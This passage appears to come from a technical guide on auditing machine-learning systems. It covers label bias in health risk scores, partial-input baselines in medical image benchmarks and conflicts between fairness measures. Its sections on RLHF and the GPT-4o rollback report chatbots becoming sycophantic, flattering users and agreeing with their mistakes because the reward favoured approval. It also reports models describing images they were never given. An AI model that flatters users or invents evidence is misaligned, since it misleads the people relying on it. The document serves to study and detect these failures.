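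According to a report collected by the AI Incident Database, regulators in New York told the company to stop using the software or to produce evidence against the study. When the researchers contacted the company, it repeated their analysis on its own national data, covering 3,695,943 patients, and got the same result. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than white patients. The company and the researchers then tried a new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, and left the rest of the system unchanged. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

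Later work suggests that the check can be done with fewer patients. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) applied a statistical method called AEquity to the same example. The method could identify which of the three labels would produce the least bias using data from 1,024 patients, half Black and half white. But a tester still has to think of the alternative labels and have records of them.

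### Models trained on human approval

Developers of chatbots face the same choice of target. No column of data records whether an answer was helpful and true, so they ask people to compare pairs of answers and say which they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score that predicts these choices. In the usual version, the chance that people prefer answer 1 to answer 2 is

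1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)),

where r₁ and r₂ are the two scores. The developers then train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly. The procedure is known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. Its target is approval, and the cases to look for are those in which people approve of a worse answer.

The most common example is sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analysed how raters' slight preference for agreement can become a strong tendency in the chatbot. In an idealised form of the training, the chance of each answer is proportional to its original chance multiplied by e^(βr), where r is the answer's score and β is how strongly training favours high scores.

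Suppose a chatbot initially agrees with a user's mistake 20% of the time and corrects it 80% of the time. Raters choose the agreeing answer in 60% of comparisons, so the reward model scores agreement higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. After training with β = 1, the chatbot will agree with the mistake 27% of the time. With β = 5 it will agree 66% of the time, and with β = 10, 94%. These numbers are invented, but they show how training can turn raters' slight preference for agreement into a much stronger tendency to flatter users, even if nobody wanted that.

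Shapira and colleagues proved that a weak push increases sycophancy if agreeing answers have a higher average score than correcting ones, and reduces it if their average is lower. Under a strong push, a few agreeing answers with extremely high scores can reverse the result. This comparison of averages is the counterpart of the check on health-risk scores, and a developer can make it before training the chatbot.

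To see how often the problem occurs, the researchers took questions with known answers and added a user's mistaken belief, for instance by having the user suggest a wrong answer and admit to being unsure. For each question they generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. In roughly 30 to 40% of cases, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. The researchers then had a chatbot write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing among more answers made the chatbot more sycophantic in cases where the agreeing answers had averaged higher, and less so where the correcting answers had. However, the chatbot wrote the 128 test answers under instructions to agree or to correct, and they may differ from the answers it gives without such instructions.

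Reward models give undeserved credit for several traits, including agreement. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five high-quality reward models and found that length, sycophancy and overconfidence still distorted their scores, despite earlier efforts to remove these biases. Scores also varied with the order of the answers and with stylistic habits typical of particular models. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) isolated single features and compared reward models' choices with people's. The models chose the more structured answer 89.5% of the time and the wordier one 60.1%. For vagueness and for jargon, their choices differed from people's in more than half of cases, and people's choices are themselves only a stand-in for quality.

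These studies began with traits that the researchers already suspected. *RewardExplainer* (2026) instead describes an automated search that proposes explanations for why one answer outscored another, tests each explanation by changing the answers accordingly, and discards those that fail. Using 50 pairs of answers, the search found six suspicious patterns in one reward model, including needless elaboration, prestigious-sounding language and uncertainty expressed in numbers.

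### ChatGPT's flattering update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI's unusually detailed account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), reports that the updated model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, including signals for whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes favour agreeable answers. In OpenAI's early assessment, the new signal and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.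 Each change had looked beneficial when the company tested it alone. An earlier statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

Another weakness of the buttons as a measure of quality is that the person who rates the answer also wrote the question. Someone with a mistaken belief may express it in the question and then reward the chatbot for agreeing. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that such ratings produce more sycophancy than ratings by independent people, but they have not tested this.

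Before release, OpenAI ran offline evaluations (fixed sets of test questions on subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality), and the results generally looked good. It also ran A/B tests, which give the new version to a small number of users and compare their reactions with other users'. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that users preferred the new version's answers and were more likely to come back to it each day. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time and its competitor Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022.

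Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. According to the company, they were mostly concerned about tone and style and did not explicitly mention sycophancy. But employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had found the model too eager to prolong conversations and validate users, and had opened a discussion channel about sycophancy. In both accounts, the company weighed a few people's impressions against good test results and chose to launch.

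The A/B test was very unlikely to expose this problem because it measured whether users liked the model, and the developers had just trained the model to be liked. Success on that test was as uninformative as the finding that Optum's software predicted cost accurately. The testers' impressions were the closest OpenAI had to a second measure of the goal. It is up to whoever approves releases to decide when such impressions should block one.

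The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, user feedback and internal monitoring had convinced OpenAI that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. That version, from late March, was also sycophantic, so the repair was incomplete. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept it because going further back would have meant losing improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

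OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy to its release process and committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to add a trial phase for volunteers and give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction is probably closer to the real goal than a click on a button, but it is still a form of approval, and people can stay satisfied for a long time with a chatbot that misleads them.

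Interests were less fully aligned in this case than in that of the health-risk score. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that by April 2025, ChatGPT's managers had come to treat the rate at which people returned to it as an important measure. OpenAI says that people return because the product is useful, but a company that gains from frequent use has some reason to tolerate flattery, at least until users complain.

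### Tracing the goblins to a reward

A stranger case from the same company shows how to trace an odd behaviour back to the reward that caused it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models began mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and that of "gremlin" by 52%, but no test score fell. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked the colleagues investigating this to check for the two words as well. The increases did not seem alarming until GPT-5.4 brought a larger one.

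The investigators first looked for where the word occurred. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and one of the options was called Nerdy. It accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". To compare rates, divide each share of mentions by the matching share of responses:

Nerdy: 66.7/2.5 = 26.7

all others: 33.3/97.5 = 0.34

The rate under Nerdy was therefore about 78 times the rate elsewhere. A trend spreading across the internet would not have produced such a concentration. But this did not yet show that training was a cause, because the Nerdy personality's written instructions to be playful and to acknowledge the strangeness of the world might alone have led the model to mention goblins occasionally.

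Next, the team compared outputs from the model's training that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. Holding the task fixed matters because some tasks, such as writing a fairy tale, tend to produce both creatures and high rewards. One reward signal, which developers had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality, stood out because it gave higher scores to the outputs with those words in 76.2% of the datasets.

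This is good evidence that the reward encouraged the habit, but it does not establish that the word itself raised the score. Outputs with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways. Replacing the goblin with something duller and leaving the rest of the output unchanged would separate the two explanations. The distinction hardly mattered for the repair, since training made goblins more common in either case.

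The team still had to explain why the creatures also appeared for people who had never chosen Nerdy, since developers had applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present. Tracking both conditions during training showed that mentions without the instructions rose by nearly the same proportion as mentions with them. If the rate under Nerdy doubled, the much lower rate elsewhere roughly doubled too. One reason this can happen is that a model uses the same weights in every conversation, whatever instructions it is given, so a change to the weights can affect all of its output.

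A rewarded habit can also spread through training data, because developers often use a model's own outputs as examples for further training. If the habit appears in those examples, the model can pick it up more strongly and produce even more examples of it for the next round. OpenAI found many goblins and gremlins in the examples used to train GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did, which fits this explanation.

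OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then, so the company had to rely on an instruction to suppress those words in Codex, its coding tool. Goblin metaphors do little harm, and they were easy to count because the word is rare in ordinary writing. The effects of a reward that slightly favoured more confident medical advice, for example, could spread by the same routes, but there would be no specific word to search for.

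### When nobody can measure the goal

The health-risk study worked because the same patients' records contained both costs and illnesses. The health measures were still imperfect, because a patient has to see a doctor before anyone can record a chronic illness or a blood pressure. If Black patients had less access to care, some of their illnesses are missing from the records, so the true gap was probably larger than the study found. In other cases, a flaw shared by both measures could hide the gap entirely. The *Playbook* therefore advises comparing several measures with different flaws.

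Some goals have no second measure. Courts use scores that predict arrest because nobody has a record of all the crimes people commit. Amsterdam had a related problem with a model for screening welfare applications, because its labels depended on officials' subjective judgments. A tester in this position can still write down the goal and the label and describe how they might differ, but cannot measure by how much.

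*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) showed that adding more inputs, which developers sometimes hope will make up for a poor label, can make matters worse. Suppose that police make an arrest for half of all offences in one neighbourhood and for a quarter in another. In both neighbourhoods, half of the people arrested last year will commit one offence this year. A rule that uses neighbourhood to predict arrest will give these people a score of 25% in the first neighbourhood and 12.5% in the second. The scores predict arrest correctly, but they rate people in the first neighbourhood as twice as risky as people in the second who are equally likely to offend. Without neighbourhood as an input, the rule would give both groups the same score.

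Their general result is that leaving out an input improves predictions of the true outcome if, among people who are alike on all the other inputs, it is associated with the label in one direction and with the true outcome in the other. This holds at least when the prediction is linear in that input. The result qualifies the *Playbook*'s advice to concentrate on the label and not the inputs. It is also hard to apply, because the data include the label but not the true outcome, so only the first association can be measured. When Zanger-Tishler and colleagues examined 25,918 felony cases from a US county, they had to simulate the offending, and whether to include the neighbourhood depended on their assumptions about offending.

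Statistical methods for finding suspicious labels have a similar limit. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) tested one on software that outlines regions of an image. The method looks for disagreements between the labels and a trained model's predictions. When the bias was moderate, it identified which group had the faulty labels and in which direction they erred. When the errors were so systematic that the model learned them too, the disagreements faded and the warning weakened. The paper recommends treating the results as a sign of possible bias and confirming it with a small set of carefully checked labels.

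Where possible, collecting even a few such labels may be the best remedy. One organisation that worked with the *Playbook*'s team wanted to offer help to people with uncontrolled diabetes. The usual label is a high result on a blood test, but this treats everyone who has never had the test as healthy. The organisation instead trained its rule only on people with a test result, applied it to everyone, and planned to send home-testing kits to the untested people with the highest scores. In early results, the rule disproportionately identified patients of color and residents of poorer neighbourhoods.

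## Checking whether the answer can be guessed without the evidence

A label can record exactly what people want and still be predictable from something irrelevant, such as a scanner tag that matches the diagnosis. The easiest test for this is to withhold the input that should decide the answer and measure how accurately the answer can still be predicted. If a program can diagnose a lung disease about as well from the scanner's identity as from the X-ray, a high score on those X-rays is poor evidence that a model can read them.

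### Running the test

Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, describe the procedure in four steps.

1. Choose which part of each case to keep. It might be only the metadata (facts about the record, such as its source or date), only part of the text, or the question without its image.
2. Remove everything else from the training cases and the test cases.
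3. Train a new model from scratch on what remains.
4. Measure its accuracy on the reduced test cases.

At the hospital with the scanner tags, a model that sees only the tag would score 95%, while guessing would score 50%. The score of a model without the evidence needs to be compared with the score from guessing, or from always giving the most common answer. *NeuroQA* (2026), a set of questions about brain scans, reports that a model without the images answered 44.6% correctly, 5.1 percentage points above guessing. On MedBookVQA, a set based on medical textbooks, the figure was 49.2%, or 24.2 points above guessing. The scores are similar, but MedBookVQA's larger margin over guessing is a much stronger warning that its questions can be answered without the images. The worst case is when a model without the evidence scores nearly as well as the full model, because the giveaway could then account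 for nearly all of the full model's score.

A high score from the model trained in step 3 shows that the data contain a cue that gives away the answer, so a test on those data can't establish that any model relies on the right evidence. The score doesn't show whether the model people plan to use relies on that cue. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) checks this for a particular model by moving the cue while leaving the rest of the case alone. Testers often skip the training and give a finished model the reduced input. This is quicker, but the score then also depends on how the model handles missing input.

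The method became popular in research on language. In one common task, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. To build the datasets, researchers paid people to write the second sentence. In an example from *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), a writer contradicted a caption about a woman selling bamboo sticks by writing that she "is not taking money for any of her sticks". Writers often used negation to produce contradictions, so a model could guess the answer from the word "not". In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018), Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues trained models on the second sentence alone. On six of ten datasets, the models did better than always guessing the most common answer. On one of the largest, they scored 69%, against 34% for that guess.

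### A fake-news corpus that gives away its answers

In *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, Verma (2026) ran several such tests on a widely used collection of real and fake news. The collection combines 21,417 articles from the news agency Reuters with 23,481 from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. The reported accuracy of programs trained on it is routinely above 98%, although judging whether a story is true generally takes evidence from outside the story.

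Verma found three instances of data leakage, which occurs when a model has access to information that gives away the test answers and would not be available in real use. The real articles had one of two subject headings and the fake ones had one of six others, so a model that saw only the heading got every test case right. The name "Reuters" appeared in 99.2% of the real articles and 0.04% of the fake ones. The training set contained exact copies of 19.4% of the test articles, so a model could get those right by memorising them.

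Verma measured performance with F1, which combines the share of "fake" verdicts that are correct with the share of fake articles found. A perfect model scores 1. A simple model based on word frequencies, which was not given the subject headings, scored 0.994. After Verma removed the agency's name and the duplicates, it still scored 0.981, and the best of four simple models classified 99.1% of the remaining test articles correctly. When Verma shuffled the labels as a control, performance fell to the level of guessing, so the high scores did not come from a fault in the testing program.

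Removing the obvious leaks had therefore not explained the high scores, and Verma went on to weaken the model in other ways.

| Restriction, after removing the leaks | F1 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.981 |
| Headlines only | 0.927 |
| Only 543 training articles | 0.933 |
| 1,000 most informative words deleted | 0.926 |

The most informative words included "said" and the days of the week for real articles, and "video" and "featured" for fake ones. Verma concludes that the model detected the publishers' house style, which is spread over so many words that filtering can't remove it. More powerful models had the same problem. DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, beat the best simple model on the ordinary test (0.999 against 0.991). But when the training and test articles came from different subject headings, DistilBERT scored 0.69 and the simple model scored 0.94, after an adjustment for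 the smaller share of fake articles.

Finally, Verma tried three models on 1,267 political statements that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated. All three were less accurate than a program that always answers "real", which would be right 56% of the time. The statements average 18 words and the news articles average 415, so some of this failure may be due to the change in format.

### Medical images that models did not need

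A vision-language model takes both an image and a question about it, so a tester can leave out the image. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, did this with four leading models of 2025 on six standard sets of questions about images and videos, three of them medical. They define the mirage score as

accuracy without images / accuracy with images.

The models averaged 70 to 80%. Averages for the question sets ranged from 60 to 99%, with the medical sets near the top.

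The mirage score needs careful interpretation because it includes lucky guesses. On one medical set, GPT-5.1 answered 877 of 2,000 questions correctly without images (43.9%) and 65.5% with them, for a mirage score of 67%. Each question had five options, so random guessing would get 20% right. Subtracting 20 points from both figures gives 23.9/45.5, or 53%, so about half of the model's advantage over guessing remained without the images. Another of the six sets used yes-or-no questions, on which a model with 80% accuracy with images would have a mirage score of 62.5% if it guessed randomly without them.

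Asadi and colleagues also carried out the full four-step procedure. They trained a small text-only language model on 100,000 questions about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On held-out questions, it beat all the leading vision-language models they compared and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. This is strong evidence that this set of questions is a poor test of reading X-rays.

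GPT-5.1 generally scored lower when the researchers told it that the image was missing and asked it to guess than when they left out the image without comment. A tester who announces the omission may therefore underestimate how well a model can answer from the text alone. Models that were not told the image was missing often described one anyway. In a clinic, a failed upload could then lead to a confident diagnosis based on an image the model never received.

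To repair the question sets, the researchers deleted every question that at least one of three models had answered correctly without the image. This removed about three quarters of the questions in each of three sets. On the remaining microscopy questions, GPT-5.1's accuracy with images fell from 61.5% to 15.4%. Both results make the problem look worse than it is. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, of questions, so the filter would discard about half of even a flawless set. The 15.4% accuracy is below the 20% expected from guessing, probably because the filter keeps questions whose wording leads these models to a wrong answer. The researchers recommend using the filtered sets only to compare the models used in the filtering.

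Training a model on images doesn't necessarily make it use them. In *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?*, Zafar, Murali and colleagues (2026) tested a model that scored 56.5% on 400 medical questions when given the images and 34.5% without them. A version trained further, with rewards for correct answers on about 23,000 image questions, scored 58.8% with the images and 54.8% without. The extra training had mostly improved the model's ability to answer from the text.

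### Swapping the image instead of removing it

A large drop in accuracy without the image doesn't prove that a model reads images well, because the model may have refused to answer. In *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?*, Felizzi, Riccomi and colleagues (2025) replaced the images in 60 Italian medical exam questions with blanks. Accuracy fell by 27.9 points for GPT-4o and by 2.4 to 8.5 points for three other models. GPT-4o's drop was largely due to refusals, which are the right response to a missing image.

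Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, avoided this difficulty by swapping images. They asked eight systems 2,548 yes-or-no questions, most of them about whether a chest X-ray showed a particular condition. For the questions about conditions, they kept the wording the same and substituted another patient's X-ray, for which the correct answer was either the same or the opposite. A system that looks for the condition should mostly keep its answer when the correct answer stays the same and change it when the correct answer changes. The table gives results for six of the systems, leaving out a weaker text-only model and a classifier that used only the image.

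| System | Accuracy on all questions | Correct answers changed by a same-answer swap | Correct answers changed by an opposite-answer swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 68.8% | 22.3% | 53.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65.0% | 25.7% | 48.4% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 58.2% | 23.9% | 53.5% |
| MedGemma-27B-text (no image) | 55.3% | 0% | 0% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 47.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 46.6% | 13.6% | 15.0% |

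LLaVA-Med, a model built for medicine, answered yes to every question. Mistral's answers changed about equally often after either swap, so they did not depend on the condition. The first three systems used the image, but they kept about half of their correct answers when the X-ray supported the opposite answer.

MedGemma-27B-text, which received only the question, outscored two systems that also received the X-ray. It answered yes to 93% of the questions about conditions. It therefore scored 91.8% on a block of 452 questions where the condition was always present, more than any vision-language model that used the image. On a block where the correct answer was yes for 650 questions and no for 750, it scored 46.4%. A fairer measure is balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on yes cases and no cases, which is 50% for any system that always gives the same answer. On the questions that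 required the image, Gemma reached 63.4% and the text-only model 53.0%.

The audit also shows why removing the image can give misleading results. The researchers replaced every X-ray with random noise or a photograph of a cat, and every answer that the three vision-language models that used images then gave to a question about a condition was "no". Their accuracy on the questions they answered therefore equalled the share whose correct answer was "no".

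Lotfinia and colleagues tested whether the same three models relied on the right part of the X-ray by blacking out the region that a radiologist had marked as showing the condition. This changed 17.5 to 33.5% of the models' correct answers, while a black box of the same size in a corner changed 3 to 10%, so the models depended partly on the marked region. An unchanged answer is harder to interpret, because some evidence often remained outside the box. Two radiologists who read 100 of these X-rays kept most of their own correct answers when the region was hidden, changing 38% and 13% of them.

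On 200 cases, half with the condition and half without, two radiologists scored 86% and 82%, while the systems scored 50 to 73%. On a separate set of 80 cases that all had the condition, three radiologists scored 59 to 81%, while LLaVA-Med scored 100% because it always answered yes. Comparisons with experts therefore need to include cases where the right answer is no.

The swap has its own weakness because it changes everything in the picture. X-rays of sick patients may also contain more tubes or come from a portable scanner, and a model that relied on these would pass the test. The rule that reads the scanner tag would also pass if the substitute X-rays came from the same hospital.

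### Legitimate context and missed giveaways

Some of the accuracy that remains without the images may be legitimate, because a patient's age, symptoms and history are evidence that a doctor would use too. The text of one Italian exam question described a 73-year-old man with several rough, brown, clearly bordered growths on his trunk. GPT-4o correctly identified a harmless skin growth without the photographs. The model may have reasoned from the description or memorised the published question, and Felizzi and colleagues could not tell which.

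Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MedQA-MM*, argue that testers must judge each question separately, because a chest tube in an X-ray may be the subject of the question or may reveal a diagnosis that the model should have made from the lungs. Across 7,706 medical questions, the models they tested averaged 62.6% accuracy with all the information, 54.0% without the image, and 29.7% with only the answer options. Nobody can diagnose a patient from a list of options, so any accuracy above guessing with the options alone is suspect. One clue was that the correct option was often the longest. When the researchers rewrote the options in 306 questions to remove this clue, accuracy fell by 6.6 points, which shows that the models had been using it. The 54.0% without the image is harder to interpret, because the text includes clinical details that may justify the answer.

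A model that scores low with the evidence withheld may still use a shortcut when it has the evidence. Feng and colleagues built a dataset of sentence pairs with a code word in each sentence. Words A and B together meant that the second sentence followed from the first, A and F meant a contradiction, and A and D meant neither. Each code word occurred equally often with all three answers, so a model given only one sentence could learn nothing from its code word, but a model given both sentences could get the answer from the two code words without understanding either sentence.

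Feng and colleagues found a milder version of this in real data. A model that saw only the second sentence scored 70.1%. Adding the last noun of the first sentence raised this to 74.6%, so the model now solved 15% of the cases it had previously got wrong. One such noun was "camera". People in captions tend to smile at cameras, so "camera" in the first sentence and "crying" in the second suggested a contradiction. A tester who had tried only the second sentence would have classed these cases as free of giveaways. Feng and colleagues point out that nobody can list every giveaway a model might use, so a clean result rules out only the ones the tester tried.

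## Comparing decisions and errors across groups

A rule that predicts the right label from the right evidence can still work better for some groups than for others. Testers can check for this by calculating selection and error rates separately for each group. The results can be hard to interpret, because two groups can be equal on one rate and very different on another.

### Which measure answers which question

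| Measure | Question | What the tester needs |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | Does the rule choose the same share of each group? | Decisions |
| False positive rate | Among people who should not be flagged, does it flag the same share of each group? | Decisions and true outcomes |
| Meaning of a score | Do people with the same score have the same chance of the outcome, whatever their group? | Scores and true outcomes |

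Testers commonly compare selection rates in hiring because nobody learns how rejected applicants would have done in the job. False positive rates matter most when a flag leads to a penalty or an investigation. When a flag brings help, such as a place in an extra-care programme, testers compare false negative rates because the people harmed are those who needed help and were missed.

Staff who act on a score need to know what it means. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, calls a score well calibrated if each value corresponds to the same likelihood of the outcome in every group. Calibration sometimes requires the rule to use a protected attribute. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, point out that women are typically less likely to commit a violent crime than men with similar criminal histories, so a score that ignores sex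 overstates women's risk. Wisconsin therefore uses separate risk tools for men and women.

A simpler version of the check tests whether the share of people above the threshold who are correctly flagged, called the positive predictive value (PPV), is the same in each group. A well-calibrated score can fail this check because the flagged members of one group may score further above the threshold than those of another.

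### Why the measures conflict

In this invented example, a welfare office uses a rule to flag claims for investigation. Groups A and B each have 4,000 claimants, and mistakes are more common in group A's claims. In each group, the rule flags 70% of the claims that contain mistakes, and 80% of the claims it flags do contain mistakes.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Mistaken claims | 2,000 | 1,000 |
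| Mistaken claims flagged | 1,400 | 700 |
| Correct claims | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| Correct claims flagged | 350 | 175 |
| False positive rate | 17.5% | 5.8% |

People with correct claims are three times as likely to face an investigation in group A as in group B, even though a flagged claim is equally likely to be incorrect in both groups.

The same reasoning works for any numbers. Let p be the share of a group's cases that are true cases (here, mistaken claims) and TPR the share of true cases that the rule catches. In a group of N people, the rule correctly flags TPR × pN of them. Each correct flag comes with (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, which is 0.25 when PPV is 0.8. Dividing the wrong flags by the (1 − p)N people who should not be flagged gives

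FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × TPR.

If PPV and TPR are equal across groups, the false positive rates can differ only through p/(1 − p), which is 1 in group A and 1/3 in group B.

The office can make the false positive rates equal, but another measure will then differ between the groups. If it lowers group A's rate to 5.8% and keeps 80% of that group's flags correct, it will catch only 23% of A's mistaken claims. If it instead accepts a false positive rate of 17.5% in both groups and still catches 70% of mistaken claims, it will wrongly flag 525 people in group B, and only 57% of that group's flags will be correct.

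Chouldechova derived this equation to explain a dispute over COMPAS, a commercial score of a defendant's risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica had found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be rated high risk. The developer, Northpointe, replied that high-risk ratings were correct about equally often for both groups. Chouldechova examined the scores of 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants from Broward County, Florida, and found that both claims were true. In these data, 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white defendants reoffended, so p/(1 − p) was 1.04 for Black defendants and 0.64 for white defendants. Even with equal PPV and TPR, the false positive rate would have been 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. COMPAS also rated a larger share of Black reoffenders than white reoffenders high risk, which widened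 the gap.

The choice of threshold did not cause the conflict. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) reports that ProPublica counted scores of 5 to 10 as high risk. Some critics thought this cutoff was too low, but Chouldechova also found a substantial gap at the higher cutoff they preferred.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores without any threshold. They asked for three things at once: calibration in each group, the same average score x for true cases in both groups, and the same average score y for everyone else in both groups. A short argument shows why this rarely works. If scores are calibrated, a group's average score must equal p, so

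px + (1 − p)y = p.

Rearranging gives (1 − p)y = p(1 − x). Two groups with different values of p can satisfy this with the same x and y only if x = 1 and y = 0, which means perfect prediction. All three conditions can therefore hold only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal values of p. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that coming close to all three conditions requires coming close to one of these two cases. The result also applies to scores that people assign by judgment.

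Equal selection rates conflict with equal error rates too. A group's selection rate is

FPR + p × (TPR − FPR),

so if two groups have the same error rates and different values of p, their selection rates match only when TPR equals FPR. A rule with that property flags mistaken and correct claims equally often, as a coin toss would. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) reaches the same conclusion. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) works out how much accuracy an approximate version would cost. If the welfare office wanted equal error rates and selection rates within 5 percentage points of each other, its rule would have to be wrong on at least 30% of claims. Flagging nobody would be wrong on 37.5%.

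### The argument over equal error rates

Since the measures conflict, someone has to choose between them. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) proposed that true and false positive rates should be equal across groups, a condition it calls equalized odds. Decisions may then differ between groups only to the extent that true outcomes do. One advantage is that a model that works well only for the majority can't satisfy this condition.

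The moral argument is that people who should not have been flagged are penalized for what others did if their group puts them at higher risk of a wrong flag. Chouldechova calculated the effect for a simple policy that gives longer sentences to defendants rated high risk. Among defendants who would not reoffend, the difference between groups in average sentence equals the extra time multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. If the extra time is 12 months and the false positive rates are 17.5% and 5.8%, as in the welfare example, the difference is 1.4 months.

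*Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) argues that equal error rates give members of both groups the same incentive to comply with a rule. In its model, people decide whether to comply based partly on how much compliance will change their chance of a favorable decision, and that change depends on the difference between the true and false positive rates.

Corbett-Davies and Goel object that error rates depend on how risk is distributed within a group as well as on how the rule treats people. Suppose a score measures everyone's risk accurately and the same threshold applies to all. If more members of one group lie just above the threshold, the rule will flag more people in that group who turn out not to have needed it, and the group will have a higher false positive rate. Equalising the rates would mean treating people with the same risk differently.

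*Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, a review by Coots, Linn, Goel and colleagues, illustrates the consequences with lung cancer screening. Scans find cancers early, but they cost money, cause anxiety and can lead to needless biopsies. The recommended threshold is a 2% risk of cancer, which the review treats as the point where the expected benefits and drawbacks balance. The table shows what happens to participants in a large screening trial at that threshold, and which thresholds would make the groups equal.

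| Group | Share recommended for screening at 2% | Share of people with cancer missed at 2% | Threshold for equal screening rates | Threshold for equal miss rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 62% | 13% | 2.0% | 2.1% |
| Black | 74% | 10% | 2.6% | 2.3% |
| Hispanic | 36% | 44% | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| Asian | 35% | 28% | 1.2% | 1.3% |

Equal screening rates would deny scans to Black patients with a risk between 2% and 2.6%, who would benefit from them on average. Equal rates would also send Hispanic and Asian patients with a risk as low as 1.2% for scans likely to do more harm than good. Equal miss rates would have similar effects. Coots and colleagues therefore recommend judging a rule by its consequences for the people in each group.

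This argument against moving thresholds to equalise a rate is strong, but it assumes that the risk estimates are equally good for everyone. A tool that misses 44% of Hispanic patients with cancer may lack information about what causes cancer in those patients, and better information could lower that figure without giving anyone needless scans. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) likewise argues that reducing false positives need not increase false negatives. Some of the tied rules produced by underspecification may also have smaller gaps than others without being less accurate. A gap in error rates is therefore worth investigating even when equalising the rates directly would be a mistake.

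Calibration does not guarantee fairness either. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that estimates risk from an applicant's neighbourhood alone and ignores income and credit history. If people of different races in the same neighbourhood default at the same rate, the score is calibrated. But the bank will refuse creditworthy minority applicants who live in high-risk neighbourhoods. A bank could do this deliberately, or an inexperienced developer could do it by leaving out useful inputs. The healthcare software was also well calibrated by race for the label it predicted, which was cost.

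The size of a calibration gap also does not show how much harm it does. Coots and colleagues built two models of diabetes risk, one using age and body-mass index and the other adding race. The model without race clearly underestimated the risk of Asian patients and overestimated that of white patients. But the two models agreed on whether to screen 94% of people, and most of the others were so close to the threshold that screening made little difference to them. Under a simple measure of screening's benefits and drawbacks, adding race improved the overall result by only 0.2%.

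Judging a rule by its consequences requires someone to put a value on each outcome, which Coots and colleagues acknowledge is difficult and may mean reconciling people who disagree. It is harder still when supply is limited, as with donor kidneys, because giving a kidney to one patient means denying it to another. A team should choose its measure before seeing the results, because with several to pick from, it can probably find one that makes its rule look fair. Amsterdam had to choose among measures for its welfare model.

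### Adverse impact and the level of pooling

American employment regulators use a measure based on selection rates. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. Adverse impact occurs when the ratio is below 0.8, known as the four-fifths rule, and the gap is statistically significant. To test for significance, a tester computes

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[s(1 − s)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)],

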